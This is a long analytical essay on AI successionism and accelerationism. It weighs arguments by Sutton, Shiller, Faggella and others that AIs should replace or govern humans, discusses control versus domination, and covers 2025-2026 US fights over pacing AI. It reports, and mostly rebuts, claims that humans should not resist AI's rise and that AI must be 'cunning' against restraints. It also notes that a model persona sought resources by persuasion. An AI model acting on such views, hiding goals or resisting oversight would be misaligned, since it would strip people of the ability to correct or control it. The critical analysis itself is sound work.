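The roboticist Hans Moravec, from whom Land borrowed the story about clay and DNA, called intelligent machines our "mind children" and used the phrase as the title of a 1988 book. The following year he described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century", a remark Torres quotes in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. The family comparison makes replacement sound like success, since most parents hope their children will outlive and outdo them. But it leaves out the human children, and most parents would not be comforted if a machine took their child's place.

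Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, based the argument on justice rather than family. Elon Musk testified in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital life, and that OpenAI existed because of this. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk more fully. In his account, he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. We have only Musk's side of this exchange, and he was suing OpenAI when he gave it, so he had an interest in presenting its founding as a defence of humanity. The best-known statement of Page's view is also second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, summarized it in *Life 3.0* (2017) as the belief that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

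The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in the 1970s for discounting an animal's suffering just because of its species. The charge has some force against anyone who would ignore a conscious machine's pain because the machine is made of silicon. But it doesn't support the reply that Musk attributes to Page. A person who thinks all races matter equally can still object to one race exterminating another, and the same holds for humans and machines.

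Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn from reward, has argued for succession in talks and interviews. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and then build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. His forecast includes both routes that Torres separates.

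Sutton gives a separate argument for welcoming AI's rise to power, since a forecast that it will happen is not a reason to welcome it. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the appearance of stars, planets and life. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, he says, whereas designers who understand a mind can change it deliberately. He adds that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to hand AIs the future, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would hand them the future on those grounds.

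Sutton is less clear about what people may do if they don't want a successor. He told Patel that change should be voluntary. At the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, however, he argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise. In another talk, quoted by Truthdig, he conceded that AIs might "displace us from existence" but still advised against resistance. This advice conflicts with his call for voluntary change, because people who may not resist a change have no real choice about it. The abstract of Sutton (2026), *The future of AI*, calls for embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and opposes centralized control based on fear.

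Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to turn the idea into a cause. In his interview series, which includes *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, he looks for intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", which he calls worthy successors. In September 2025 he told an invited audience in New York that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further.

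A person's consciousness doesn't pass to a machine that somebody switches on elsewhere, so the comparison to a flame passing between torches is misleading, though attractive. Nobody mourns the old torch because its flame continues in the next one. When a machine replaces a person, one mind ends and a different one begins, as when an old man dies in one hospital ward while a baby is born in another.

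### The argument and Shiller's version of it

Without the metaphors, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Value does not depend on biology. A joy or an insight matters just as much in silicon as in a brain.
2. AIs could have much more of what is valuable than humans can.
3. We should bring about as much value as we can.
4. So, once such AIs are possible, we should make way for them.

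*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives a more careful version of the argument. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness, and that we could fairly easily leave out the defects we inherited from evolution. Evolution favoured traits that kept our ancestors alive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so we grow old, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly.

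Shiller then borrows a puzzle about future generations. Suppose a government keeps burning coal, and its decision affects who meets whom and therefore which children people have. In 2200 people live in a hotter and poorer world. They can't complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it other people would have been born instead. Most of us still think the government did wrong. Shiller infers that we shouldn't take a small benefit for ourselves if future generations, whoever they turn out to be, would lose far more than we gain.

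If that is right, he argues, we should also make sacrifices to benefit future generations. We can only choose between possible populations, not raise or lower the well-being of particular people who don't exist yet, so a duty not to pick the worse-off population looks much like a duty to pick the better-off one. Besides, nearly every policy with distant effects does some harm, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly adopt any policy. Shiller concludes that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations whenever this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if those generations are machines.

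He thinks that means engineering our own extinction and giving the resources to artificial creatures, though he rules out force and suicide. Each generation might be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but doesn't say that anyone is obliged to take part. In a footnote, he finds it about equally plausible that we should also end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

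Shiller also considers whether we could improve ourselves instead, but he thinks starting again would probably be simpler because our bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair. He adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland. He answers the suggestion that struggle makes life worthwhile by arguing that designers could give their creations exactly as much struggle as is good for them, whereas humans are unlikely to have the ideal amount by luck.

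Invented numbers can show how much the argument proves if all its premises hold. Suppose the Earth can support either 10 billion humans, each with a well-being of 50, or 100 billion AIs, each with a well-being of 90. The totals are 500 billion and 9,000 billion, so the AIs' world is 18 times better. Now suppose 10 million humans remain, using a thousandth of the planet's resources. The total falls by slightly less than 0.1 per cent. Shiller accepts something like this when he says we could keep small human communities for the sake of diversity.

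The sacrifice needed to spare humanity becomes much smaller still if the AIs leave the planet, as most successionists expect. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that used all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us the Earth. A strict maximizer would still want that last fraction, but anyone with even a slight attachment to humanity could accept that loss. The three premises therefore support creating a great many happy AIs much more strongly than they support getting rid of people.

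### Would the machines feel anything?

It is easier to accept that value doesn't depend on biology than that we could tell which machines have value. Shiller offers only a short argument for artificial consciousness. If artificial neurons can do what natural ones do, we could assemble them into a creature that behaves as we do, and we would have considerable reason to think it feels as we do. This argument applies to a machine that copies the structure of a brain. It applies much less to a chatbot, which learned to talk about feelings by predicting the words of people who had them.

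Shiller calls doubt about machine minds "a very reasonable stance", especially doubt that we could ever know we had created one. But he warns that anyone who rejects his conclusion only for this reason will have no objection left if science shows that machines can have minds.

The doubt matters a great deal until then. Suppose, using the invented numbers again, that the AIs have a one in ten chance of being conscious. The expected value of their world is then a tenth of 9,000 billion, or 900 billion, which is still more than the humans' 500 billion. Anyone who simply maximizes expected value would go ahead, despite a nine in ten chance that nobody would be left to experience anything. Most people would take this as a reason to distrust the calculation. Faggella should distrust it too, because a successor without consciousness would put out the flame he wants it to carry.

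The machines' own statements can't settle the matter. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, points out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, by now an old model, already persuaded people to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. He warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. (Most of his essay concerns why the idea spreads, which is a different question from whether it is true.)

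### The better forest

Successionists who say that AIs could have more value than humans need some idea of what there would be more *of*. One opponent illustrates the difficulty with a parable. A "forest successionist" offers a walker a forest of plastic plants and drones that would be greener and have more birds than the real one. The walker prefers real plants, and mentions their smell, their variety, the insects and the rustling leaves. The successionist promises plastic versions of all these, with more of each, and calls the walker a backward hominid for objecting.

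Nobody can list their values completely enough to let a machine maximize the list and discard everything else. Scientific measures don't solve this problem. Suppose value is complexity, which mathematicians often define as the length of the shortest program that would print a given text. A page of random letters then scores higher than a page of *Hamlet*, because the patterns in English allow a shorter program to print it. Faggella avoids the usual measures by coining his own word, "potentia", but this kind of counterexample can't be tested against it until someone defines it well enough to measure.

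Some readers of the parable took the forest successionist's side. One of them objected that a plastic forest is obviously worse and that the comparison should be with a better forest. American forests are already much poorer than they were. Loggers have cut 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, and an invasive fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader imagined a forest with trees the size of redwoods, peaches and walnuts to pick, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, no ticks, and bears that never attack anyone. He would gladly see it replace many of today's forests, though not all, because he values variety.

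This is a good reply because it shows that we can recognize an improvement without a formula for value, and that "it would be different" is a poor objection to a better world. Another reader was baffled that anybody could disagree with the forest successionist.

But the better forest is better for the people who walk in it, because they eat the peaches and don't get bitten. Replacing humanity would remove those people as well as the trees, so the case for improving forests supports this only if the new walkers matter as much as the people they replace.

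### Value to whom?

In the Vox article, Sigal Samuel asks the successionists who the more valuable species would be valuable to. She argues that value is "always value to someone" rather than something that comes from the cosmos, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

This counts against Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, since the universe probably doesn't have one. It is less effective against Shiller, because if his machines are conscious, their lives are valuable to them. Humans and machines would then each be valuable to themselves, and Samuel's principle doesn't determine which should have the Earth.

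It does leave room for partiality. Parents may spend their savings on their own child's education even if a stranger's child would get more out of the money. Shiller suspects that attachment to our species is a bias like racism or sexism. Some of it surely is, as when people ignore the suffering of pigs. But racism wrongs people who already exist, and a machine that nobody has built isn't wronged by staying unbuilt. A living woman who wants grandchildren does have a complaint against a plan for there to be none.

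Shiller would say that the coal example rules out this reply, because there too we have duties to nobody in particular. Many people will reject his step from not harming the future to improving it. A couple who expect to have a healthy, happy child don't seem to do anything wrong by declining to adopt an embryo that would probably become a happier one. We can think that whoever lives after us should have a good life without thinking that we must choose the happiest possible inhabitants. Shiller calls it extreme to think that we owe future generations little, but he doesn't really address this more moderate view.

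His principle also requires that extinction cost us only a little, which may not be true. Much of what people do makes sense to them because later generations will use the bridge they build or carry on their research. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, calls this continuing line of human-like lives a collective afterlife. He argues that artificial offspring could help to provide one and so make our own lives more meaningful. That would reduce the cost of extinction to the last generation, but Danaher's argument supports adding artificial lives to human ones, and the afterlife would be at least as secure if humans continued too.

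A successionist can question the word "our" further. One reader who defended the better forest said he felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, because he expected neither to share his values. He may well be right about the values, but many people care about their descendants, as a family cares about a great-grandchild it will never meet, without first asking what those descendants will believe.

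### Consent, and whether anyone could undo it

Shiller wants extinction to be voluntary and would let people have natural children if they choose. This makes extinction very unlikely, because practically everyone would have to agree to stop having children, and to go on agreeing for centuries. If one million people carried on and each couple raised four children, their numbers would double every generation and reach about a billion after ten generations.

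Kulveit concludes that because most humans want their children to inherit the future, the main ways to bring about a succession in practice are force and trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to make that decision for everyone who might come later. Successionists could reply that we make decisions for future people all the time, and that keeping humans in charge also decides for the AIs who might have lived. But unlike a succession, building a road or even changing a constitution leaves later generations able to reverse the decision.

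The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, avoids part of the problem by arguing only that control should pass to AIs. He thinks AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to handle very rapid change. He compares a handoff to representative democracy, in which voters already leave most decisions to others. Giving conscious AIs political rights might be enough to achieve this, since they could eventually outvote humans. Humans could keep nearby resources while AIs arranged distant parts of space.

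His account of the stakes depends on bold estimates. He guesses that a future aimed at a compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value. If so, leaving humans in charge would lose more than 99 per cent of the possible value. These figures have the same problem as the plastic forest, because the theories disagree about what to count. He himself notes that one leading theory's ideal world might be actively bad according to another.

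He would not hand over power to today's systems. He first wants evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, that they are good at philosophy and open to changing their minds, that their preferences are stable, and that they have already done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. One reader asked an AI to criticize the essay and posted the result beneath it on the website of its publisher, the research group Forethought. One of the AI's objections was that philosophers don't agree about population ethics, so nobody could write a test to show that a machine had found the right answer. Another was that probably no law could make machines much more intelligent than humans give power back.

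Even a convinced successionist has a reason to be patient, because a handoff to AI would be hard to reverse. If a successor civilization would last a billion years, waiting another century would shorten its lifespan by one ten-millionth. Waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good successor by more than that. Kulveit suggests using the time to make humanity wiser, individually and collectively, and letting that wiser humanity decide. Bentham's Bulldog worries that efforts to prevent a handoff now might prevent it forever, and a long delay has other dangers, such as nuclear war. Neither concern is a reason to rush to build whichever AI works first.

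Kulveit also accuses successionists of switching between two claims. When challenged, they defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might someday be good. Otherwise they talk as if the succession we are likely to get, if nobody prevents it, would be good. Shiller's argument supports at most the modest claim, because he assumes we can give the machines whatever traits we like.

### Speed and succession are separate questions

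Successionism is distinct from accelerationism, since someone can want a successor but oppose a race to build one, or want AI as fast as possible because they expect it to serve humans. In *AI After Us* (2026), a conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, Faggella discussed how the two views compare and which successions to avoid.

| | Wants or accepts an AI successor | Wants humans to remain |
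|---|---|---|
| **Faster** | Land; Verdon in 2022 | Andreessen |
| **Slower, or only under conditions** | Faggella; Bentham's Bulldog (control only) | Most supporters of a pause |

Faggella belongs in the lower row because he thinks only a "worthy" AI should succeed humanity, which is a high standard. Companies in a race will release whichever AI works first, and it may be neither conscious nor wise. He has long urged governments to coordinate on developing advanced AI instead of competing over it.

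Land is hard to place because he says that whether he favours the process is beside the point. He is in the upper row because he sides with capital against everything that slows it down. Andreessen's place depends on whether one believes him. Truthdig suggests that the e/acc movement's friendly statements about humans may be marketing, because Verdon confirmed in December 2022 that the consciousness he wants to preserve need not be human. That is good evidence about Verdon, but Andreessen's own manifesto promises cheap goods and billions more people, and his praise for Verdon shows only that he tolerates post-humanists.

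People can support a pause without opposing a successor forever. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for strict limits on advanced AI, would let an international agency raise its cap on computing power if that became safe. Kulveit, who considers successionist ideologies false and dangerous, accepts that some future version of humanity might want to hand over to a successor. People with these views could support the same treaty as Faggella today while disagreeing completely with him about its purpose.

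Some people don't fit in the table. Shiller doesn't say how fast to develop AI, and his argument doesn't depend on when conscious machines arrive. Sutton accepts a successor and opposes controls based on fear, which puts him closer to Verdon than to Faggella, but he hasn't called for a race.

### Torres's wider category

Torres thinks the word "successionism" excludes too many people. They prefer "pro-extinctionism", which covers anyone who favours the disappearance of our biological species, whether new AIs replace it or people turn themselves into something else. Torres sees this outlook throughout what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres treats these seven movements as one worldview and regards it as the orthodoxy of Silicon Valley.

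The phrase "human extinction" is ambiguous. Transhumanists, who want to improve human beings through technology, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often say that preventing human extinction is among the most important things anyone can do. Torres points out that many of them count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity", so by their definition every member of *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction having occurred. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, writes that keeping humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". Musk presents himself as a humanist opposed to extinctionists, yet his company Neuralink aims to merge human brains with AI.

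"Pro-extinctionism" is a seriously flawed classification, though, because it groups someone who would let machines kill everybody with someone who hopes for an implant that improves her memory. Both futures might end with no unmodified humans, but in the second nobody has to die, and everyone who changes may have wanted to. One reader commenting on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* calls a future in which humanity survives and ordinary transhumanism then transforms it "pretty excellent". Describing that reader as favouring extinction hides his disagreement with Torres about whether a transformed person is still one of us.

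Torres also tends to classify people by the consequences Torres expects from their plans. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that medicine might someday greatly lengthen lives and that digital copies of human minds might help people overcome physical limits, though with risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that humanity should die out, but lists him as a pro-extinctionist because Torres expects posthumans to see no reason to keep us. That prediction might be correct, but someone who supports a technology and denies that it will lead to extinction is not advocating extinction.

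Torres acknowledges that some people want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, but considers this "coexistence view" hopeless. The category is therefore only as sound as that judgement. Torres also puts a time limit on the definition of a humanist, writing in the Truthdig article that the real humanists oppose the replacement of our species "within the next few centuries or millennia". By that standard, a longtermist who expected people to turn into something else over a million years would be a humanist.

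## Control and domination in accelerationist thought

Torres doubts that posthumans would see any reason to keep us. Even if they did, machines, or the few humans who own them, might rule everyone else. Accelerationists of every strand have views about this, but they use the word "control" for almost any kind of power, from a thermostat's to a police state's, and some of their arguments depend on not distinguishing between these meanings.

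### Control, domination and alignment

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach, and then to reach them reliably. This kind of control need not be over anyone. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. To be in control, he would have to keep noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it, with enough power to overcome whatever gets in his way. He would also need to be able to change his goals.

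Domination is power over others that they have no means of checking. The political philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates it with a slave whose master is kind. The master may never interfere, but the slave still depends on his mood. Alignment means making an AI pursue the ends that somebody intended.

Control, domination and alignment can each exist without the other two. A woman sailing alone across an empty lake controls where she goes, but she dominates nobody and has no AI to align. Between 1958 and 1961, Mao Zedong's government dominated China's peasants but had very little control. It could send any peasant to any field or furnace, and no peasant could stop it, yet it didn't get the grain it had planned for, and tens of millions of people starved. A medical AI that works towards curing a patient's cancer, as her doctor intended, is aligned even if the treatment fails and nobody has power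 over anybody.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which whoever first builds a superintelligence will keep it under control and use it to disable every rival's defences. In this forecast, the AI is aligned with its operators, and everyone else is at their mercy. Solving alignment therefore does not determine whose intentions the AI will serve.

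People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. If thousands of automated purchasing systems reacted to one another and emptied the supermarkets, shoppers would lose control of their food supply, though no AI would be ruling them. Some writers object that humanity never had control and so can't lose it, which is close to what unconditional accelerationists believe. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, and always ask who has it and at what level. Someone with no say over the world economy can still decide what to have for dinner, and would notice losing that choice.

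### The AI as captive

Land regards human control of technology as in itself a form of domination, with machines as its victims. In *Cyberpositive*, he and Plant accuse Wiener of building a cybernetics of stability to fortify the present against the future, and just afterward they use the phrase "Human Security System". They thought a science of keeping systems stable, as a thermostat does, served people who wanted nothing to change.

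In *Meltdown*, Land extends the phrase to government at every scale and attacks the left for defending the self, the family, the community and the nation. He describes artificial intelligence arriving as a slave, "grasped as property" and locked in "Asimov-ROM", a name that combines the unbreakable laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots with computer memory that can't be rewritten. In Land's account, police are waiting for the AI when it appears, so it "has to be cunning from the start". Land also wanted to escape the system in his own thinking. An essay quoted in FoAM's *nick land* describes his search for some signal from outside that wasn't merely humanity's reflection of itself.

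As the fiction illustrates, a machine that loses something whenever it reveals its goals has a reason to hide them, so badly designed restraints could teach it to deceive. But removing the restraints would help only if the hidden goals were harmless, and Land doesn't think they are. He also doesn't share the abolitionists' hope that former slaves and former owners would live under the same law; he expects one side to disappear.

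Sutton objects to controlling powerful AIs on moral grounds, arguing that it would make them slaves. Chin and colleagues summarize a more limited argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm. He argues that self-control is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AIs may be bad. In reply, Vacek argues that people should have limited but considerable control over AIs.

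Constraining an untested system is different from enslaving it. A slaveholder takes someone's labour for life, and nothing the slave does will earn release. A hospital that lets a new surgeon operate only under supervision also limits what she may do, but it has a reason she could accept, and the supervision ends once she has shown her skill. Keeping a new AI away from the power grid is like the hospital's rule. We don't know whether the AI has experiences, but patients on ventilators would die if it cut off the electricity.

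This defence justifies only part of what AI companies do. They own their models, sell the models' work and retrain them when they misbehave, and no test exists that a model could pass to leave. If the models turned out to be conscious, this arrangement would look much like the one Sutton condemns. Legal rights would be one way to change it. Anyone who appeals to testing should therefore say which results would end the constraint.

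Even then, it wouldn't follow that humans should take Sutton's advice not to resist AI's rise. Giving AIs their freedom wouldn't require giving them power over humans. People might also keep control of what they care about without commanding AIs at all, as a town can avoid floods by moving to higher ground without controlling the river.

### Handing over the decisions

Chin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI could leave people powerless. Machines might rule us directly (domination), undermine our ability to get what we want (incapacitation), or simply become the ones who determine the future (disenfranchisement).

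Spike Art Magazine argues that runaway technocapital is already subjugating us, through a "creeping erosion of human intellect" and a lack of protection for workers rather than through any singularity. Eroding people's intellect is closer to incapacitating them than to dominating them. Workers without protection often are dominated, but by other people. When a company uses an app to cut a driver's pay and he has nobody to appeal to, the company has unchecked power over him.

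Disenfranchisement could also be voluntary. Bentham's Bulldog recommends that humans hand decisions over to morally reflective AIs, but he wants evidence that the AIs are trustworthy, good at philosophy and open to changing their minds. He thinks humans should give an AI only the decisions it is intelligent enough to make, and should keep most decisions until AIs are immensely more intelligent than humans. Before the full hand-off, he thinks there should be a period when humans still make the biggest decisions, mostly in consultation with AI.

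He takes seriously the danger that a company or government would build an AI to serve its own interests and then hand power to it. As one safeguard, he proposes an international project, with tight legal restrictions on who may build such systems, comparable to those on nuclear weapons. Another is to require leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to agree on a plan while human and AI investigators watch for collusion. The models' agreement would be less reassuring if they had learned from much the same text and shared the same errors, rather than making independent mistakes.

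He answers the charge that this disenfranchises people by saying that we already deny children the vote and don't ask the uninformed to choose cancer treatments. He also argues from the possible number of digital minds, which Bostrom has suggested could be a quadrillion times the number of humans. Even if AI government had only a one-in-a-million chance of helping each digital mind, it would help, on average, a billion of them for every human who lost a say. But with a multiplier that large, almost no amount of doubt could change the answer, and the same calculation would justify disenfranchising people on much weaker grounds.

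Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping humans in charge with AIs as their advisers. He compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, which would only make the play worse. However, the beginner and Carlsen share the goal of checkmate, while much of politics is a dispute about which goals to pursue.

A deeper problem is whether people could change their minds. He wants an early hand-off to be reversible through a legal process something like a constitutional convention. He also expects the AIs' most valuable decisions to be ones that most humans oppose, perhaps about the suffering of wild animals, and those decisions would lead people to call the convention. If the convention works, humans can cancel much of the benefit he hopes for. If it doesn't, the AIs have power that nobody can check, and people are like the slave with the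 kind master, however wise the master is.

Initial consent doesn't remove this difficulty. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person shouldn't be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Handing over power would also bind people who voted against it. If future digital minds have interests of their own, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, that is a reason to give them some power, but it doesn't show that they should have nearly all of it.

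### Countries run as companies

Land's politics is about some humans ruling others. In *The Dark Enlightenment*, Land (2012) presents and develops the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. *The Darkness Before the Right*, published in The Awl, calls Yarvin the nearest thing neoreaction has to a founder and Land its other pole.

Land's argument against democracy is about incentives. He quotes the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who compares a king to an owner and an elected politician to a temporary caretaker. An owner looks after the property because he will still have it in twenty years, while a caretaker who can use it only until the next election takes what he can. Land adds that opponents can use whatever one party leaves in the treasury against it.

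Yarvin's remedy is to treat the state as "a business which owns a country". Shareholders would elect a board, with one vote per share, and the board would hire and fire the managers. In Land's account of how this might happen, someone would first work out who really holds power, including those who sell political favours, and convert their influence into shares. The shareholders would then appoint a chief executive to maximize long-term profit. Residents would be customers with no say in politics, but they could leave, which Land sums up as "No voice, free exit". Yarvin's nearest examples are Frederick the Great's Prussia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai.

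Such a state appeals to accelerationists because it would have less reason to act as a brake. But King Leopold II of Belgium is a counterexample to Hoppe's premise that secure ownership makes a ruler careful. Leopold personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. His agents took hostages and burned villages to force people to collect rubber, and historians' estimates of the dead run into the millions. His ownership was secure, but he valued quick profits from rubber more than the people who gathered it.

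Exit is also a weak check. According to *The Dark Enlightenment*, Yarvin gave up on libertarianism because nobody can cage or control a sovereign power, and constitutions bind it only as far as it allows. If so, nobody can force a company-state to keep its borders open either. A company-state that wanted to keep its residents could do what East Germany did in 1961, when it built the Berlin Wall after losing close to three million people. In other cases, shareholders may be glad to see a resident leave. If a disabled man pays £5,000 a year in taxes and his care costs £20,000, a state run for profit is better off without him, and every other such state has the same reason to refuse him.

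So the owners treat residents well only as long as they find it profitable, which is domination by the definition above. Singapore may well be pleasant to live in, but its citizens do vote, and the governing party pays attention to the results.

### Who was ever human?

In a 2014 blog post called "Hyper-Racism", Land wrote that ordinary racists care about crude existing categories. He expected a further division as successful people kept marrying one another until they became a genetic elite. He thought the settlement of space would act as an additional filter, and that humanity might eventually split into separate species.

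In a 2018 article quoted by Collegium Wikia, Lê says that Land values capitalism for making all humans obsolete and regards racial conflict as trivial next to a new species of machines. That may describe Land's priorities, but it doesn't make his 2014 prediction harmless, because the prediction still ranks people, by intelligence instead of skin colour. The prediction also fits badly with the rest of his theory. New species usually take many thousands of years to form, but Land expected AI to overtake humans within decades, so machines would make his elite obsolete before it could become a new species.

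In *Notes on Blacceleration*, the American artist and writer Aria Dean (2017) challenges the contrast between humans and capital that both Land and his left-wing critics rely on. Land sides with capital against the human, while Srnicek and Williams want humans to take capital over. Dean points out that enslaved Africans were both humans and capital, since their owners bought, sold and mortgaged them. In 1781 the crew of the British slave ship *Zong* threw 133 Africans overboard. The ship's owners claimed on their insurance, as they would for lost cargo, and a London jury at first found in their favour.

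Dean builds on Cedric Robinson's idea of racial capitalism, which holds that capitalism developed through racial slavery and can't be understood without it. The usual Marxist account begins with a worker who has only labour to sell, but a slave could not sell even that. In a 2008 blog post, Alex Williams called for a "radically inhuman" subject to oppose capitalism, and Mark Fisher asked who this could be. Dean answers that capitalism had produced such a subject through slavery centuries earlier, and that accelerationists failed to notice.

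This exposes an oddity in Land's *Meltdown*, which uses the image of slaves' chains to describe machines that didn't exist but says almost nothing about the people who had worn them. Dean's history also supports a modest version of Sutton's worry, because it shows that property law can treat beings with experiences as equipment for as long as that is profitable.

Dean is less persuasive in suggesting that Black radical thought should therefore give up the idea of the human. Many enslaved people and their allies demanded to be included in that idea. The British abolitionists' best-known emblem, from 1787, showed a kneeling man in chains above the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" If machines wiped out humanity, they would kill the descendants of enslaved people along with everyone else. Still, when accelerationists say that "the human" will lose or keep power, it is reasonable to ask which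 humans have had power.

### Does regulation concentrate power?

E/acc's founders oppose regulation partly because it gives power to a few corruptible officials. Regulation can also help big companies when it imposes the same fixed cost on every developer. If every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on safety tests, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half and might have to close. A legislature can avoid this by exempting small developers.

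The argument doesn't explain why power in AI is concentrated now. Srnicek puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors at up to 92 per cent. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. At 92 per cent, Nvidia alone would contribute 8,464, and the 2023 American merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold about 64 per cent of cloud computing, contribute at least 1,365, which is high but much less extreme. Nvidia reached its position by selling better chips and accompanying software, before the United States had any general law on AI safety.

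Capital is concentrated too, since much of the investment in AI comes from the same three cloud companies. The accelerationists' favourite mechanism, the feedback loop, works against them here, because a company with more chips can train a better model, attract more customers and buy more chips. Amadori and colleagues report a further fear that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If two laboratories start level, and one's systems double in capability every five months while the other's double every six, the first laboratory's systems will be twice as capable after thirty months.

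Acceleration can concentrate power at least as much as regulation can. E/acc supporters could respond that the solution is still competition, which Andreessen's manifesto promises. But new competitors need chips, and antitrust action against the companies that dominate the chip supply is a form of regulation.

### The political fight over slowing AI

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump still supported removing legal obstacles to AI, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

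The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. The group wanted a single national framework in place of differing state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to an opposing group, Public First Action. Andreessen is an avowed accelerationist, but a company could prefer a single set of rules without sharing his philosophy.

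On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research might speed progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" AI progress.

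ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the signatories' request. They wanted the option of slowing down before deciding whether to use it. They wanted governments involved because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Land used the same reasoning to explain the cannon of the Italian city states.

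The argument grew much louder in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He also asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) welcomed this challenge. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried the related charge that the companies wanted to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel".

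Sacks's question has some merit. John Schulman, a signatory, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government gets involved. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and companies that privately agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. A public rule that applied to all of them would avoid both problems, but critics call that regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour.

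In his letter of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, counted five branches of regulation in the proposal and reported that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

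Anthropic has a lot at stake. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, reports that it filed for a stock market listing in October, with talk of a $2 trillion valuation. Tests and resident evaluators would also cost a new competitor proportionally more than they cost Anthropic. But a compulsory wait would hurt the leading company most, and a government that can block training can block Anthropic's. If Anthropic had wanted only to keep rivals out, it could have asked for something less risky to itself.

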